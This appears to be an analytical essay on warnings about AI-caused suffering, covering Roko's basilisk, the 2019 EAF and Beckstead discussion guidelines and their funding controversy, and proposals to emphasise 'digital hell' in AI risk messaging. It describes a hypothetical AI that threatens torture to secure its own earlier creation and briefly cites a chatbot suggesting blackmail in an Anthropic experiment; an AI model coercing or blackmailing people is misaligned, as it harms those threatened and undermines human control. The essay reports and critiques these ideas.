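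In the survey, the public and AI researchers both estimated a 60% chance that people could tell whether an AI had subjective experience, so a digital hell might run for years while experts disagreed about whether the AIs in it could experience anything. Dreksler and colleagues found much less support for protecting such systems than for protecting animals. But 41% of the public agreed that developers should never build AI with subjective experience, while 31% disagreed. Among researchers, 17% agreed and 59% disagreed. A ban would be a more reliable safeguard than protecting these systems after they are built, because there would be no victims.

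### Roko's basilisk

The most famous warning of machine-made torment began as a post on LessWrong in July 2010 by a user called Roko. Alignment Forum's *Roko’s basilisk* sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A benevolent superintelligence would want to exist as early as possible, because it could then prevent more harm.
2. It would therefore want people living before it to give all the money they could spare to the cause.
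3. It can't change the past. But people who foresee that it will punish those who held back might give more.
4. So it may have a reason to commit itself to punishing them. It would single out those who had thought about this argument, because the threat could have influenced only them.

A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and here just understanding the idea supposedly puts the reader in danger. Roko offered the argument as a reason never to build an AI that reasons this way, and he did not want people to obey the machine.

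The obvious flaw is that people have already donated or not by the time the AI exists, so torturing them would use up resources and gain it nothing. Roko tried to avoid this with an unorthodox theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had proposed. Under that theory, two agents who can predict each other may keep promises, and perhaps carry out threats, even when doing so brings no benefit at the time. Yudkowsky answered that nobody on Earth knows enough about a future AI to be blackmailed in this way. An AI would also do better to let people believe the threat and then not carry it out. Most LessWrong users rejected the argument too.

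Yudkowsky nevertheless called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. One reason he gave was that it might give people "horrible nightmares". Roko had reported that someone at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) was already having them. Yudkowsky later said he had behaved foolishly. He said he had never believed Roko's version but had worried that some variant might work, and had been shocked that anyone who thought they had found such an idea would publish it.

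LessWrong's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk made the idea famous. Other websites wrote about it because it was forbidden, and RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, spread the assumption that LessWrong's members believed the argument. As *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out, the ban gave members little chance to correct this. In 2014 *Slate* called the idea "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". It later reached the celebrity pages when, according to The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, it sparked the couple's relationship.

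Yudkowsky is still criticized over Roko's basilisk. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* calls it an "unhinged" belief and holds it against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because the idea first appeared on Yudkowsky's site. A reader could easily conclude that he believes it, but he rejected it and tried to stop it from spreading.

The episode is a good argument against deleting an alarming idea in public and angrily explaining why. It is weaker evidence that suppression always fails, because we would not know about any similar posts that other moderators removed without anyone noticing.

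Since then, the idea of digital torment has reached a large audience through fiction. In "White Christmas", a 2014 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, police leave a digital copy of a suspect alone in a simulated cabin, where a thousand years pass for every minute outside. Public talks on s-risks have been drier. Max Daniel, then at EAF's research institute, gave one of the first at an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017. In 2024 the YouTube channel Rational Animations released a cartoon called *S-Risks: Fates Worse Than Extinction*. Fiction may help people picture a digital hell, but it may also make the real warning sound as if it came from fiction, as the *Terminator* films do for warnings of extinction.

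### The 2019 guidelines

Nine years after the ban, people who worked on s-risks tried a gentler way to limit what others wrote. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, were worried about readers who combined three beliefs:

- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- People should do whatever their own calculations favour, even if it violates common-sense ethics and nearly everyone else's values.
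- People should take their ideas literally and act on them in unconventional ways.

Someone who holds all three beliefs might decide that human extinction would prevent a great deal of suffering, and then try to cause extinction or obstruct the people working to prevent it. EAF already argued against the second belief and regarded the third as a core idea of effective altruism, so under the guidelines, writers should do less to promote the first.

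Vollmer and colleagues make four requests. They ask writers to minimise the chance that a reader ends up contemplating extinction, mainly by discussing practical ways to reduce s-risks rather than how bad the future could be. They also ask writers to present opposing views more fairly than academic custom requires, and to encourage cooperation between people with different values. Finally, they ask writers to use vivid descriptions of suffering only where the main point depends on them, and to add context and caveats. They accept that such descriptions can convey how bad an experience is, but think they may provoke "rash emotional decisions" and distort people's sense of what is likely. A writer who follows this advice could still say that someone might torture uploaded minds, but would need a good reason to spend a page on one victim's agony, and would have to say how probable they think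 it is.

The guidelines cite no study for the claim about distorted probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's result supports it, while Sloman's suggests that the distortion could go either way. The worry about rash conclusions is harder to test, but it has some basis. Under *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, one commenter proposed destroying human brains so that nobody could ever scan them, and claimed that this might prevent more suffering than any charity, while acknowledging that the idea was unpopular. The essay tells readers that fear of s-risks is no reason to end their lives, but its argument relies on a contested theory about parallel universes. It would help a frightened reader more to hear that these scenarios are speculative and that people are working to prevent them.

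The guidelines also state that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive, a point that vivid warnings tend to leave out. They work on s-risks mostly because they give suffering unusual moral weight or because few others do the work. To speak plainly, such a researcher should describe the worst case and add that they don't expect it.

Nick Beckstead's *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, last updated in July 2019, is for people who write about extinction and the long-term future. Beckstead worked at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of AI safety research. He asks these writers to acknowledge that humanity could survive and still have a future containing "significant tragedy/suffering", for instance because of conflict between AI systems. He also asks them not to imply that everything will be fine as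 long as humanity avoids extinction, and to say when an argument assumes that future lives will be good on average. He recommends discussing ways to prevent astronomical suffering too, but only with receptive audiences and in line with EAF's guidelines.

MIRI, Bostrom, MacAskill and several effective altruism organisations endorsed Beckstead's text. Five years later, MIRI adopted a strategy of speaking bluntly about extinction. That strategy is compatible with the endorsement, since Beckstead asked people to mention an additional danger and not to soften the one they already feared.

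Both documents put honesty before cooperation. When a writer can't reconcile the two, EAF's guidelines say to "side with honesty", and Beckstead says the same of promoting the truth. He also warns against treating ideas as more plausible than one thinks they are. But a writer can follow both rules and still leave out the gloomiest truths, and the dispute came to centre on this freedom to choose a subject.

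### Simon Knutsson's criticism

Stefan Torges, one of EAF's directors, sent both documents to Simon Knutsson in July 2019, before either was public. Knutsson, a doctoral student in philosophy in Stockholm, had been a researcher at EAF's institute. Torges described a "coordinated effort" and expected a good outcome for both sides. EAF would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent", and in exchange, others would take its concerns into account in widely read works. EAF had already commented on a forthcoming book about existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord.

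Knutsson (2019) published his objections that October. Open Philanthropy had awarded EAF $1 million in the month he received the documents, and Beckstead was one of the two people who investigated the grant. Knutsson says he gathered from an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. He also says he was told, in essence, that he would probably be eligible for funding if he followed them. He objected, too, that the guidelines covered scholarly publications and suggested citing Beckstead's dissertation and works by Beckstead's colleagues. Torges had asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted. Knutsson saw all this as hidden pressure on research and public debate, although he wrote that he did not mean to accuse anyone at EAF of malice.

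He also doubted that fear of violence was the whole motive. Several of the endorsers, he argued, had promoted moral views close to utilitarianism, which critics have long said could justify killing everyone if happier beings took their place. If the endorsers were so worried about dangerous conclusions, he thought, they should have worried about their own theories too. His point about consistency is fair, but Beckstead did warn that discussing matters of cosmic importance in this style raises the risk of extremism, and he asked writers on his own side to counter it.

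Knutsson asked Torges in writing whether the grant depended on the guidelines. Torges replied that he could not share more, and later said that EAF was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. Open Philanthropy said it had nothing to add to its public page about the grant.

The Effective Altruism Foundation gave a fuller answer in its review of 2019, after it had published the guidelines. Its list of mistakes included not seeking feedback systematically and not publishing the guidelines sooner. It also wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. It therefore saw a connection between the guidelines and the grant, but it did not say that the grant was conditional on them, and whether it was remains unknown.

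A commenter on the review thought the exchange was lopsided because writers worried about extinction only had to mention dangers they already considered bad, while suffering-focused writers had to cite arguments against their own moral views. EAF's representative answered that both documents asked for honest and balanced writing, that balanced arguments would persuade more people, and that most of the feedback had been positive. The commenter accepted that the arrangement might still be fair.

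It is reasonable to ask people not to inspire violence and to include caveats, but the secrecy did more damage than these requests. A reader in the summer of 2019 might have noticed that essays on s-risks sounded fairly hopeful, but could not have known that the field's main organisation was encouraging this. Anyone judging from published work how worried these researchers are has the same problem.

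EAF's s-risk work continued under the name Center on Long-Term Risk, which planned to evaluate the guidelines' effects at the end of 2020 but postponed this, according to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. In its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, the center extended its commitment to the guidelines to at least the end of 2022, after talks with Open Philanthropy's staff, and promised a more thorough evaluation that year.

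### The case for raising hell

*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* recommends nearly the opposite. It claims that warnings of extinction have failed with leaders, who have heard similar warnings about nuclear war and climate change. It suggests asking them for their "P(suffering)" as well as their P(doom), and gives several reasons why pain should move them when death does not.

One argument for warning of suffering is that it could make AI less attractive to leaders who want power. For most of history, the side that could kill more people was safer, so leaders who hear that AI could kill everyone may want to get it before their rivals do. A machine that keeps everyone in agony, including its owners' children, is no use as a weapon. Warnings of extinction and of suffering both face the objection that describing AI as all-powerful makes people covet it. This argument answers that objection only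 if leaders believe they would be among the victims. A dictator who expects to control the AI may find the power to torment others attractive.

Another reason concerns old men who hope that AI will cure ageing. Suppose a leader with this hope values an endless good life at 100 and death at 0. If racing ahead gives him a 30% chance of that life and caution gives him 10%, racing scores 30 and caution 10. Now suppose that racing also carries a 5% chance of endless torture. If he thinks the torture is ten times as bad as the endless life is good, it scores −1,000, so a 5% chance of it lowers racing's score by 50, to −20. Caution scores higher as long as he considers the torture more than four times as bad as the endless life is good. If the chance of torture is only 0.5%, he must consider it more than forty times as bad. The smaller the probability, the more the argument resembles Pascal's mugging,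 and the Center for Reducing Suffering itself lists this among the open questions about its more speculative scenarios.

The essay also argues that focusing on suffering would lead to better laws. Societies ban torture without first calculating how much harm it does, and the essay proposes a similar rule for AI: "never build AI systems that can cause sustained human suffering". Regulators could act when a system makes threats, simulates pain or manipulates emotions to keep control, without having to agree on the odds of extinction. Threats, at least, are observable, and the chatbot that suggested blackmail in Anthropic's experiment already fails this standard. The general rule is much less clear, because almost any powerful system *can* cause suffering. It also mentions only humans, so it would not protect simulated minds unless the law counted them as human.

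One of the essay's arguments works against its purpose. The essay argues that aligning just one AI might do more harm than good, because if that AI cares about people, hostile AIs have a reason to torture them to put pressure on it. A reader who believes this could decide that safety research is dangerous. EAF's researchers started from the same worry about threats but looked for ways to help AI systems bargain peacefully, which gives people something to work on.

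One commenter raised the two main objections. The commenter did not believe that warnings were failing because "you and all your children and grandchildren might die" didn't sound bad enough, and argued that if leaders ignore extinction because they think it improbable, warning them of a worse and less probable outcome won't help. The commenter also thought that comparisons with hell would invite people to dismiss the whole subject as religious apocalypse in scientific language. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* also treats thought experiments like Roko's Basilisk as a form of implicit religion.

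Another participant answered that the Trump administration was part of the intended audience, and that a link to religion might strengthen the case with that audience. This is possible. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 62% of American adults said they believed in hell. But a Christian who believes in hell usually thinks God decides who goes there, and may find a man-made version blasphemous or silly.

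The reaction to Coxon's post has also weakened the essay's premise that leaders tune out extinction warnings. In September 2026, senators from both parties responded to the post, which warned of death but did not mention torture. The companies have not stopped, so such warnings may still be failing to achieve the essay's main aim.

### Did hell change behaviour?

According to the essay, fear of hell led medieval nobles to pay for cathedrals and monasteries and go on crusade, which the prospect of death alone would not have done. The essay also cites the lasting popularity of Dante's *Inferno* and the fame of Roko's basilisk as proof that suffering fascinates people more than death. The basilisk is a poor example, because much of its fame comes from the ban on discussing it, and most people who repeat the story are laughing at it. Also, many popular stories are about death.

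Medieval donors did fear for their souls, and often said so in their charters. But they also gave for prestige, family memory and political influence, and from the twelfth century much of their giving was intended to shorten their time in purgatory, which was temporary, rather than to escape an eternal hell. More importantly, the Church told them exactly what to do. Donors received prayers in return for gifts, and in 1095 Pope Urban II offered release from penance to those who went on crusade for the right reasons. In Witte's terms, this was a severe threat with very high efficacy. A warning of digital hell comes with no such remedy. Even the Center on Long-Term Risk, after years of research, wrote that its best candidate measures were either indirect, such as doing more research, or not yet reliable enough to carry out.

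Fear of damnation led many powerful men to compensate for violence without giving up what they had won by it. By tradition, William the Conqueror founded Battle Abbey to atone for the bloodshed at Hastings, but he kept England. The same fear led crusaders to commit more violence. An AI executive who came to fear a digital hell might likewise fund a research institute and keep racing to build AI.

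Modern research offers some support for the idea that fear of punishment after death affects behaviour. In 2012 Azim Shariff and Mijke Rhemtulla compared 67 countries and found lower crime rates where more people believed in hell, and higher rates where more believed in heaven. But countries differ in many other ways, and findings of this type don't always hold up. Robert Barro and Rachel McCleary reported in 2003 that economies grew faster where belief in hell was strong relative to churchgoing, but when Steven Durlauf and colleagues re-examined the link between religion and growth in 2012, they found little robust evidence for it.

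Studies of individuals provide somewhat better evidence. In 2011 Shariff and Ara Norenzayan gave students a chance to cheat on a mathematics test. Those who imagined God as punishing cheated less than those who imagined God as loving, while belief in God by itself made no difference. In 2016 Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues published a study of 591 people in eight communities around the world, who divided coins between distant strangers of the same religion and either themselves or their neighbours. People who thought their god was more punishing and knew more about human thoughts gave the strangers more.

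In all these cases, believers expect someone to watch them and punish them for their own conduct. A digital hell would include careful and reckless people alike, so fear of it gives nobody a personal reason to behave better. Roko's basilisk is the exception, because it threatens particular people for a particular failure, as religious hell does, but almost nobody obeyed it. Believers also learn about hell as children from people they trust, while no institution teaches the digital version.

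Shariff and Lara Aknin reported in 2014 that people were less happy in countries where belief in hell was more common relative to belief in heaven. They also found that writing about hell put Americans in a worse mood than writing about heaven or an ordinary subject. Widespread warnings of digital hell might have similar effects, perhaps without the restraint that seems to come with belief in a religious hell.

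### Suffering compared with death

None of the main experiments on AI warnings compares a threat of suffering with a threat of death. Health campaigns offer a distant parallel. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran advertisements about illness rather than death, in which former smokers showed how they lived with amputations or a hole in the throat. Tim McAfee and colleagues estimated that 1.6 million more smokers tried to quit as a result. The campaign worked, but nobody ran a matching one about death, and viewers could act on the warning themselves by quitting.

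An experiment on AI could use three short statements by one researcher, each giving a 10% chance of a different outcome by the same date: AI kills everyone, keeps everyone alive in lasting pain, or keeps an equal number of conscious simulations in that pain. Each statement would have a plain version and a vivid one. The vivid versions would be equally long and have the same number of concrete details, and a separate group of readers would check beforehand that they were equally easy to picture. A control group would read about something else, making seven groups in total. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size that Hoes and Gilardi's headlines had, would take roughly 390 people per group, or about 2,750 in all. Testing whether vividness matters more for suffering than for death would take several times as many.

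After the messages, participants would estimate how likely the outcome is, since the essay's critics expect suffering to seem less credible. They would also rate their trust in the speaker, say which policies they support, and have the chance to sign a real petition or give away part of their payment. To test EAF's fear, the researchers would ask them whether it would be better if humanity died out. The researchers would also measure distress, offer support to anyone who needed it, and repeat all the questions a month later.

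If the essay is right, people who read about lasting pain should sign and give more than people who read about death, even if they find that outcome less likely. If they give less, or if many of them come to prefer extinction, that would support the caution of 2019. A study of the general public would still not test the essay's central claim, which is about elites. Few chief executives will join an online experiment, but local officials and legislators' staff do answer surveys. A campaign group that already briefs legislators could toss a coin before each meeting to decide whether to raise suffering or only extinction, then record what each legislator does over the following year.
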